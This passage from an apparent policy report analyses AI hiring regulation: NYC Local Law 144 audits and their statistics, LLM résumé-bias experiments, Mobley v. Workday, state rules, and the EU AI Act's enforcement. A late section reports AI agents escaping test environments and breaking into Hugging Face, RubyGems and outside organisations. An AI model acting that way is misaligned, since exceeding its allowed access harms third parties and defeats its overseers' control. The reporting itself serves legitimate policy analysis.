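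Two phrases determine which tools the law covers. The tool must issue a "simplified output", which National Law Review quotes as including "a score, classification, or recommendation". It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the second phrase to three cases:

1. The employer relies on the output alone.
2. The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
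3. The employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The data should come from real use of the tool, and test data are allowed only if there are too few real cases for a statistically significant result. An employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

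Many tools score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, so the DCWP replaced the selection rate for these tools with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This measure can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose that 104 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and they are 30 men and 10 women, the ratio of interview rates, which matters more to applicants, is 0.33.

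The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the figure.

New York City therefore copied only half of the 1978 procedure. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test produces a low ratio must show that the test picks good workers. New York auditors don't have to check this. Given enough applicants, a program that chose among them at random would get ratios close to 1, even though it would be useless for hiring.

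### Why a pooled ratio can describe nobody

Many employers lease the same tool from a vendor, so combining their data seems sensible. Suppose employers A and B use the same tool, but B hires for more popular jobs and rejects nine in ten applicants.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1.0 |
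| Both together | 70 of 300 (23%) | 73 of 550 (13%) | 0.57 |

Employer B treats men and women exactly alike, and employer A's ratio is not far below the threshold. The pooled ratio is much worse than either employer's, mainly because most of the women applied to employer B, where nearly everyone fails, while most of the men applied to employer A.

Pooling can also make an employer's ratio look better than it is. If every pass rate stays the same but 400 women apply to employer A and 150 to employer B, 103 of the 550 women pass and the pooled ratio is 0.80. Employer A can then publish an audit that just meets the four-fifths rule, even though its own ratio is still 0.73.

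More data would not help, because chance is not the cause. A gap as large as the pooled one in the table would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so it would look much more convincing than employer A's own result. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, read the law as requiring employers to account for how their tools treat "the actual population of job seekers", and the pooled population does not match either employer's applicants.

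There is still a good reason to allow pooling data across employers. If 30% of men pass, an auditor needs roughly 860 men and 860 women to reliably detect that women pass at 0.8 times that rate, and few employers get that many applicants for one kind of job. The 1978 Guidelines accepted evidence from elsewhere only for similar uses in similar circumstances, but the city's rule has no such condition.

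An auditor could also calculate the expected number of passes separately for each employer. If women had passed at the men's rate at each employer, 45 would have passed at A and 40 at B, for a total of 85. Only 73 passed, so the adjusted ratio is 73/85, or 0.86. This ratio still averages a problem at A with none at B, but it no longer depends on who applied where.

### Who complied

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

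These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no such tool, not known about the law, or sent notices by email. Others may have decided that their software did not "substantially assist" hiring decisions. Two employers can use the same tool but give its scores different weight, so that the law covers only one of them, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this because they could count employers that complied but not employers that failed to.

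Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives a lawyer initial evidence for a case. The fine for posting nothing is at most $547,500 a year per violation, and the researchers knew of no complaints to the city.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city had surveyed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective",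 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The 17 problems are the auditors' judgement and no court has tested them, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the auditors' strictness alone. The Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), suggests a cause. The city struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants therefore often didn't know that software had screened them, and a system that relies on complaints cannot work if applicants don't know they have grounds to complain.

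The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Thrift (2026), in *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*, expects employers to face real risk after three years in which many considered the law toothless. Better phone routing and sharper reviews would help with employers that clearly use a screening tool, but would not settle which tools the law covers.

### The recruiter and the chatbot

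The recruiter from the NIST example, who pastes 60 CVs into a general chatbot, may be using an automated employment decision tool, depending on what they ask for and what happens next. The last column below is an interpretation of the rule, not a decision by the city.

| Request to the chatbot | What the recruiter does | Likely position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick the best ten" | Interviews those ten | Inside, because the recruiter relies on the output alone |
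| "Pick the best ten" | Reads all 60 and gives the list a little weight | Probably outside |
| "Score each from 1 to 10" | Combines the score with four other criteria | Inside only if the score counts for most |
| "Summarise each in three lines" | Reads the summaries and decides | Probably outside, because a summary is not a score, classification or recommendation |

The model's summaries of applicants could matter most. If the model mentions one applicant's promotion but leaves out another's, the recruiter's decision will reflect the difference, but there will be no score on record. The same happens when a loan officer relies on a summary.

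Even in the clearest case, where the recruiter interviews the ten candidates the chatbot picked, it is unclear what an auditor would examine. No vendor sold the employer a hiring tool, and the chatbot's developer has no duties under the law, which binds only employers and employment agencies. The recruiter's next request may be worded differently and concern another job. An audit of last year's shortlists would also describe the model as it was then, and it may have changed since.

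### Experiments with matched résumés

Researchers can test a language model for hiring bias without an employer's records by giving it the same résumé under different names. The method comes from Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered job advertisements with made-up résumés and found that those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Language models make the experiment easy to run at a large scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (2026) measured the gap in callbacks between male and female résumés for over a dozen models, using 48,048 résumé pairs per model across 24,024 job postings.

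The results conflict, even about which group the models favour:

- Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how close they are to the job description. White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%.
- An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Women got higher scores than men, and Black men got lower scores than white men with similar qualifications. The differences came to between one and three percentage points in the chance of being hired.
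- Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two candidates for each of 70 professions, with the names swapped to cancel out differences in the résumés. The models chose the woman 57% of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a bigger effect than the name had.
- *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models were more likely to hire the woman and rated her as better qualified, but suggested lower pay for her.

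The findings conflict partly because measuring how similar two texts are, scoring one résumé and choosing between two résumés are different tasks, and a model may be fair at one and unfair at another. When the models Rozado tested rated résumés one at a time, the advantage for women was negligible. Developers also train chat models to avoid discriminating, which may have reduced some older biases and reversed others.

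Audit results also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that short instructions not to discriminate removed the bias in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The instructions no longer removed these gaps. An auditor who used only the simple tests would have missed them.

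Other applicants can also change the outcome. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two good candidates who were hard to choose between, then added a third who was clearly worse than one of them. The models became more likely to choose the candidate who was clearly better than the third. Seshadri and colleagues (2025) found that changing the race suggested by the name on a résumé led to meaningful differences in models' summaries more often than changing the gender did. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a November experiment with matched résumés, cites both studies.

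Most of the models in these experiments are old, and the sizes of the gaps probably don't apply to current ones. The sensitivity to wording and context is more likely to hold, since it appeared in several kinds of test, but it would need checking on each new model.

#### What a gap means for the four-fifths rule

The same gap in callback rates can produce very different impact ratios. If a model calls back 30% of men and 28% of women, the ratio is 28/30, or 0.93, which easily passes the usual four-fifths threshold. If it calls back 5% of men and 3% of women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails. A small gap therefore does proportionally more harm at employers that reject nearly all applicants, which are also the employers most likely to want software to read applications.

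The two methods also detect different faults. Swapping names would not change the scores of a model that ignores names but gives lower scores for career breaks, although women would probably have a low impact ratio. If a model slightly favours men's names but the women who apply are better qualified, the ratio could be 1.0, and only the name swap would reveal the bias. An employer that wants to know whether its screening is fair needs both tests, run on its own prompts and jobs.

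Name-swap results may also become more useful in court as federal agencies abandon disparate impact. If a model rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily on the same résumé, the applicant can argue that the employer treated two people differently because of race, which is a more direct claim than one based on a gap in pass rates. It is uncertain whether a court would find intentional discrimination when no person at the company intended it.

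### Mobley v. Workday

Employers usually rent their screening software, so a rejected applicant may want to sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, which sells hiring and personnel software to employers. Employers rejected every application, and Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. Workday replied that it was not the employer and did not make the hiring decisions.

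In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. But she held that it could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed it the traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* cites a Reuters report of 22 June 2026 headlined "Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools". No court seems to have decided whether the tools discriminated, so the case has established only that a vendor may have to defend against such a claim.

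The agent theory partly fixes a weakness in Local Law 144, which places every duty on employers that cannot inspect the software. A vendor that faces liability has a reason to test its product across all its customers, and it has the data to analyze each customer's results separately.

The theory fits the developer of a general chatbot much less well. Workday sells software for handling job applications and knows what its customers do with it, whereas a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know that a recruiter is using it to screen applicants. A developer that advertised its chatbot for shortlisting candidates would be closer to Workday's position. As with medical devices, liability could come to depend on what the developer says its product is for.

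The 1978 Guidelines do not apply to age discrimination, and a New York audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Workday's tools could therefore have perfect ratios in every published audit, and the company could still lose Mobley's age discrimination case. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age out of its opinion, reasoning that age does not raise the same constitutional problem. The federal retreat from disparate impact therefore weakens Mobley's age claim less than it would weaken a claim about race.

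### California and Illinois

Ogletree Deakins warns employers not to relax because of the federal changes, since some states have moved toward regulation as federal agencies withdraw. Colorado's replacement AI law will cover hiring among other decisions, and California and Illinois already have employment-specific rules in force.

California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment discrimination regulations, effective 1 October 2025, to cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one. This is much broader than "substantially assist" and would probably include the recruiter who only asked for summaries. The regulations treat an employer's agent as an employer, which supports the argument against vendors. They also require employers to keep these systems' data for four years. To comply, an employer would have to save the recruiter's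 chatbot conversation, which would make the decision partly auditable again if somebody at the company knew about the conversation.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, including those in hiring. From 1 January 2027, businesses must give people notice, a way to opt out in many cases, and access to information about how the system reached its decision. These rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a shortlist produced by a chatbot could be subject to one set of Californian rules and not the other.

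An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in these decisions. The definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, so the rules cover chatbots built on it. A separate Illinois law from 2020 requires employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to explain the system to applicants and get their consent.

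Neither state's employment discrimination rules require an annual audit or the publication of impact ratios. The public therefore doesn't get the information that Local Law 144 was meant to produce, though that law yielded only 18 audits from 391 employers. The states regulate the outcome instead, so it matters less whether an employer's software fits a definition. A rejected applicant still has to find out that something went wrong, which is as hard as it is for a borrower who was refused a loan.

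California also changes the incentive to test. In New York, an employer that audits its tool and publishes a bad ratio creates evidence against itself. Under the Californian regulations, testing for bias, or failing to test, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court or agency can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that had tested its own recruiters' prompts on its own jobs, and changed the prompts when the results were poor, would have a much better defence than one that relied on a vendor's pooled audit of last year's model.

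## The EU AI Act: product safety law extended to general-purpose models

California and Illinois regulate how employers use hiring software, while the EU regulates the software itself as a product that its maker must check before selling, much as makers of toys and medical devices already do. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends that method to AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the first draft in 2021, which did not provide for models without a stated purpose. The European Parliament and the member states' governments spent much of the next three years adding rules for them.

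### How the EU checks a rattle

The EU has used roughly the same product safety method since the 1980s. For a baby's rattle it works like this:

1. The maker decides what the product is for. A rattle is a toy for children under three.
2. The law sets essential requirements, which are short and general. Loose parts of a toy for under-threes must be too big to swallow or inhale.
3. Standards bodies turn the requirements into tests. A tester tries to fit each loose part into a cylinder about 32 mm wide, roughly the width of a small child's throat, and the toy fails if a part fits inside.
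4. The maker carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking the product against the requirements and keeping the evidence. For riskier products, or if the maker has not followed the standards, an independent testing body often has to take part.
5. The maker signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the rattle and may sell it in every EU country. National inspectors can still order it off the shelves.

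A maker may ignore the standards and show another way that its toy is safe. But if it follows them, the authorities must presume that the toy meets the requirements the standards cover, which avoids many disputes.

The method depends on its first step, deciding what the product is for. Small building bricks for seven-year-olds would fail the cylinder test, but they don't have to pass it. The manufacturer doesn't have the final say on a toy's intended use, though. EU toy law forbids labeling a rattle "not for children under three" because the warning conflicts with the toy's obvious use.

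### The 2021 draft

The Commission kept this method almost unchanged for AI. It sorted systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A system could be high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed an independent check, such as many medical devices, or if it served a listed purpose in fields such as education, policing, migration, credit and employment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can lead to somebody being refused a loan.

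The developer of a listed system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate enough. For most listed purposes, the developer assesses the system's conformity itself. It then signs the declaration and applies the CE mark, as with the rattle.

These rules make all three assumptions of a sector framework. The intended purpose determines what to test, a known deployer can follow the instructions for use to operate the system, and the logs let an outsider check what happened. A scorecard for credit card applications and a program that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs both fit these assumptions well.

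The law defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A large language model whose developer specified only "answering questions" therefore matched nothing on the list of high-risk uses, and the developer had no high-risk duties. Those duties would have fallen on the firm that built a hiring tool on the model, possibly a company of ten people who knew nothing about its training data.

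### Two ways to fit in a model without a purpose

The member states' first solution, agreed in December 2022, was to apply the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose. A later act would adapt the details. A developer could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the agreement. Scholars soon criticised both the original design and the member states' solution.

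Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in a 2023 article on ChatGPT and the AI Act that generative AI differs from the systems the Commission had in mind because its developers do not build it for a particular context and a huge number of people can use it for almost anything. They concluded that nobody can reliably classify such a system as "high-risk" or "not high-risk", or foresee its risks before release. They proposed making general-purpose AI its own risk category, with a continuing duty to monitor for systemic risks like the one EU law already imposed on the largest online platforms.

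Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer focused on cost in a paper from the same year. Under the member states' text, a developer would have had to analyse the risks of every high-risk use its model might serve. The final Act lists about 25 such uses in eight fields, so one model would have needed about 25 sets of risk files, even without accounting for differences between countries or languages. Only the largest companies could have afforded the work, and much of it would have concerned uses that never happened. They preferred a few minimum duties for all models, high-risk duties only for actual high-risk uses, and a duty on firms along the supply chain to help one another comply.

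The first objection is the stronger one against the 2021 draft, and the second against the 2022 text. The second is similar to the problem of the 500 trials that drug-style approval would need. The final text, which lawmakers agreed on in December 2023, resembles a mixture of the two proposals.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release their models openly and for free are mostly exempt from the first two duties. For a company building a hiring tool, the most useful addition is the information about the model. It is compulsory, whereas the master file the FDA has suggested for medical chatbots would be voluntary.

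Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion calculations a second. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of systemic risks.

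The threshold has the clear advantage that the developer knows the figure before the model is finished, but it is a rough measure of danger. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, and two years later another company uses better methods to train a more capable model with half as many. The Act presumes that only the first model is dangerous enough for the extra duties. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself, but it would first have to notice the second model. Wang and colleagues' complaint that regulators fall back on what they can measure applies only to the Act's starting point.

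A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some of it comes from other industries. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares one of the code's commitments with practice in other safety-critical fields. Under this commitment, a company that signs has to decide who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors those owners, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. It also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

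The code resembles the standards in the third step of the rattle example, but it carries less legal weight. According to European Parliament Research, authorities presume compliance only when a company follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has formally adopted for a law). As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write one for models.

Like NIST's Generative AI Profile, the new chapter starts from dangers instead of purposes. This fixes the problem Helberger and Diakopoulos identified, at least for severe risks. But the chapter doesn't require anyone to check whether a chatbot ranks job applicants fairly. For that, the Act still relies on intended purpose.

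### When an employer turns a chatbot into a hiring tool

Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm can become the provider of a system it didn't build. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The third case could cover a recruiter who pastes 60 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten.

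The Act's high-risk list includes ranking job applicants. The Act exempts listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and judging applicants from their CVs is very probably profiling. Having a person make the final choice doesn't change this. According to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk because it doesn't change the system's purpose. New York's hiring law, by contrast, covers only tools that have enough influence on the decision.

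The next question is whose high-risk system it is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, make this depend on everything the developer has written about its product: terms of service, usage policy, advertising, contracts and technical documents. If these present a system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose is "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. As with the rattle, excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote it.

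The table applies the draft to four versions of the same situation.

| What the employer uses | Who probably has the provider's duties | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlisting tool that a vendor built on a language model | The vendor | The vendor depends on what the model's developer tells it |
| A chatbot that its developer presents as good for any office task, with no exclusions | The chatbot's developer | The developer has to meet hiring requirements for jobs it knows nothing about |
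| A chatbot whose terms exclude hiring, though an advertisement shows it ranking CVs | The chatbot's developer | The same |
| A chatbot whose terms, advertising and instructions all exclude hiring | The employer | The employer can't describe the model |

The Act works best in the first row, where somebody has chosen a purpose, can test for it and has an obvious reason to keep the records.

In the last row, the employer would have to do everything that the vendor does in the first row. The employer could run the chatbot on last year's applications and compare its choices with the recruiters', log the conversations, and have a second person review rejected applicants. But it could not check that the training data suit the purpose, because it has never seen them.

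Article 25 normally requires the original developer to cooperate by providing information and technical access. But it waives this duty if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion therefore gives the employer the provider's duties and frees the developer from helping it meet them. A reasonable defence is that a company shouldn't have to support a use it forbade. An employer that understood the rule would probably stop using the chatbot for hiring and buy a tool designed for it, which may be the best result available.

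The rule is weaker against employers that don't understand it or don't know what their recruiters are doing. If 5,000 firms had a recruiter who does this, the Act would in theory make each firm the provider of a separate high-risk system, with its own documentation of the same model. In practice, hardly any would file anything, and a national inspector would have no list of firms to visit.

It's also unclear whether typing a request into a chat window "modifies the intended purpose" of a system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, and may therefore take on the provider's duties. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention, but it gives the same answer as the last row of the table. If a request did not count as a modification, nobody would be responsible in the case that row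 describes. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the point. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems aren't binding, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If the draft guidelines become final, a developer that leaves out an exclusion could face high-risk duties in every listed field, so most will probably exclude all of them and revise their marketing to match. This is better than letting a one-line disclaimer decide, as US device law comes close to doing for medical chatbots. But a careful developer can still shift the duties to its customers without changing the model. A developer might also make the model refuse to rank CVs. The guidelines would be more useful if they rewarded this, because a refusal protects applicants in a way that a clause in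 the terms does not.

### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, rejected applicants and others whom a deployer's decision significantly affects can also ask for a clear explanation if the decision relied on the output of a listed high-risk system. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty is similar to the one in Colorado's abandoned 2024 law and less exact than the one in US credit law.

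Older EU data protection law gives a similar right for decisions made solely by automated means, and the Court of Justice has interpreted it broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, a chatbot's shortlist probably counts as a decision when the recruiter just interviews the people on it. The law would be harder to apply to a recruiter who only read the model's summaries.

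In a 2025 case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court decided that giving the customer a formula would not be a proper explanation. The customer had to be able to understand how the company had used the personal data, and the Court suggested that the company could show how different data would have changed the result. For a language model, the test with altered loan files would give a deployer that kind of evidence.

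Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules apply. Those rules are late.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties for listed purposes should have started on 2 August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The rest are still in development.

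The organisational standard may have come first because a standard on quality management can describe a company's procedures without specifying how accurate a hiring tool has to be or how far its results may differ between groups. Those questions are partly political and much harder to settle than the width of a cylinder. In 2021 Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Act would leave many such choices to standards bodies, in which the people affected have little say.

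In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The regulation delayed the duties for listed purposes by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
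| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

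The case for waiting is that companies would otherwise have had to comply with requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without knowing what an inspector would accept. The disadvantage is that people whom AI ranks, scores or rejects in the meantime have to rely on discrimination and data protection law. Waiting also means that a rule drafted in 2021 will not apply to hiring tools until more than six years later.

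The EU went further for machinery and partly undid the extension. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how lawmakers moved machinery to a "sectoral approach", because applying the machinery regulation and the AI Act together might have led to overlaps. AI in a factory press will therefore come mainly under machinery law. A sector rule is sensible here because machinery has its own testing bodies and inspectors, whereas no comparable sector law covers an employer's use of a chatbot.

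The draft guidelines also describe an exemption from the high-risk duties for systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule suits a product like a lift, but it is harder to apply to a hiring tool that runs on another company's language model. The developer may replace the model while the vendor changes nothing, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a change in the tool's design.

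### First enforcement against model developers

The postponement didn't affect the chapter on models, which the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes powers to request documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective action. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations and fines and allows for independent experts. The AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve models before release, so its method is still closer to the regulation of toys than of drugs.

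The office probably has too few staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, had found the supervision very cooperative until then. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported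 that more than 30 companies separately got questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then face a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of annual turnover.

The harder cases came from tests that went wrong. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a report by Euronews. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models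 escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository.

It is disputed whether the Act covers such incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation", built on ideas such as placing a product on the market. Product law can wait until a toy goes on sale because the toy can't hurt anybody's child while it is still in the maker's workshop. The Act likewise exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. But it defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes a model that broke into a company by mistake. The Act thus still assumes that a system has an intended purpose, even in its rules on testing, where the newest risk appears.

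The Commission says the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." This reading fits the chapter's aim better, since a duty to prevent loss of control would be odd if it began only at launch. Whether it fits the exemption is less certain, and a court may have to decide. The dispute matters less for a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong, because its developer's duties had clearly begun.

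Even a clear answer would leave the remedy uncertain. Withdrawal is the strongest tool in product law, but a company can withdraw one model and continue with the next. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators instead check whether companies keep their promises in the code of practice, and specify what companies might have to do, such as cutting off a model's internet access until they fix a safety problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident. The AI Office could enforce that commitment without first deciding which model was on the market, although a company that objected would probably argue that the code can't require more than the Act does.

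## Outside auditors and self-regulation, borrowed from finance for AI companies

When AI models broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, EU officials had trouble applying product law because the problem was how the companies ran their tests. Finance has two established ways of checking how a company behaves. Independent accountants audit listed companies, and an industry-funded body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Several people proposed a similar body for AI that summer, and in September six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

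### How a company audit works

Managers of a company listed on a US stock exchange prepare its annual accounts under a long, fixed set of accounting rules, and an outside accounting firm tests them. If the company reports that customers owe it $300 million, the auditors pick a sample of customers and ask them what they owe. The auditors also decide how large an error has to be to matter, often about 5% of profit before tax. At a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, that is $10 million. Errors totaling $3 million would probably not change the auditors' opinion, but errors of $30 million would, unless the company corrected them.

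The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made several changes:

- Auditors of larger companies also test internal controls, the company's own procedures for preventing errors. One example is a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also record it.
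- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and receives its reports, so the managers no longer choose who checks them.
- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits and inspects the audit firms, the largest ones every year.

Chief executives must also certify the accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison.

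### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, but a brokerage firm must join it to trade securities, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Fees from its more than 3,000 member firms pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA.

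Lawyers call FINRA a self-regulatory organisation, but the government can overrule both its rules and its penalties. FINRA writes rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and the supervision of staff. The SEC has to approve major changes, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

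This arrangement has sometimes failed. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor supervised the dealers and had not stopped them. The SEC then required the predecessor to put more outsiders on its board, and FINRA later set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas counts this history as an advantage because a new body could adopt these reforms from the start. That is fair for known faults, but Thomas also argues that the worst AI harms may be irreversible, so it is less reassuring that a regulator improves after each scandal if the first could be a catastrophe.

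### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

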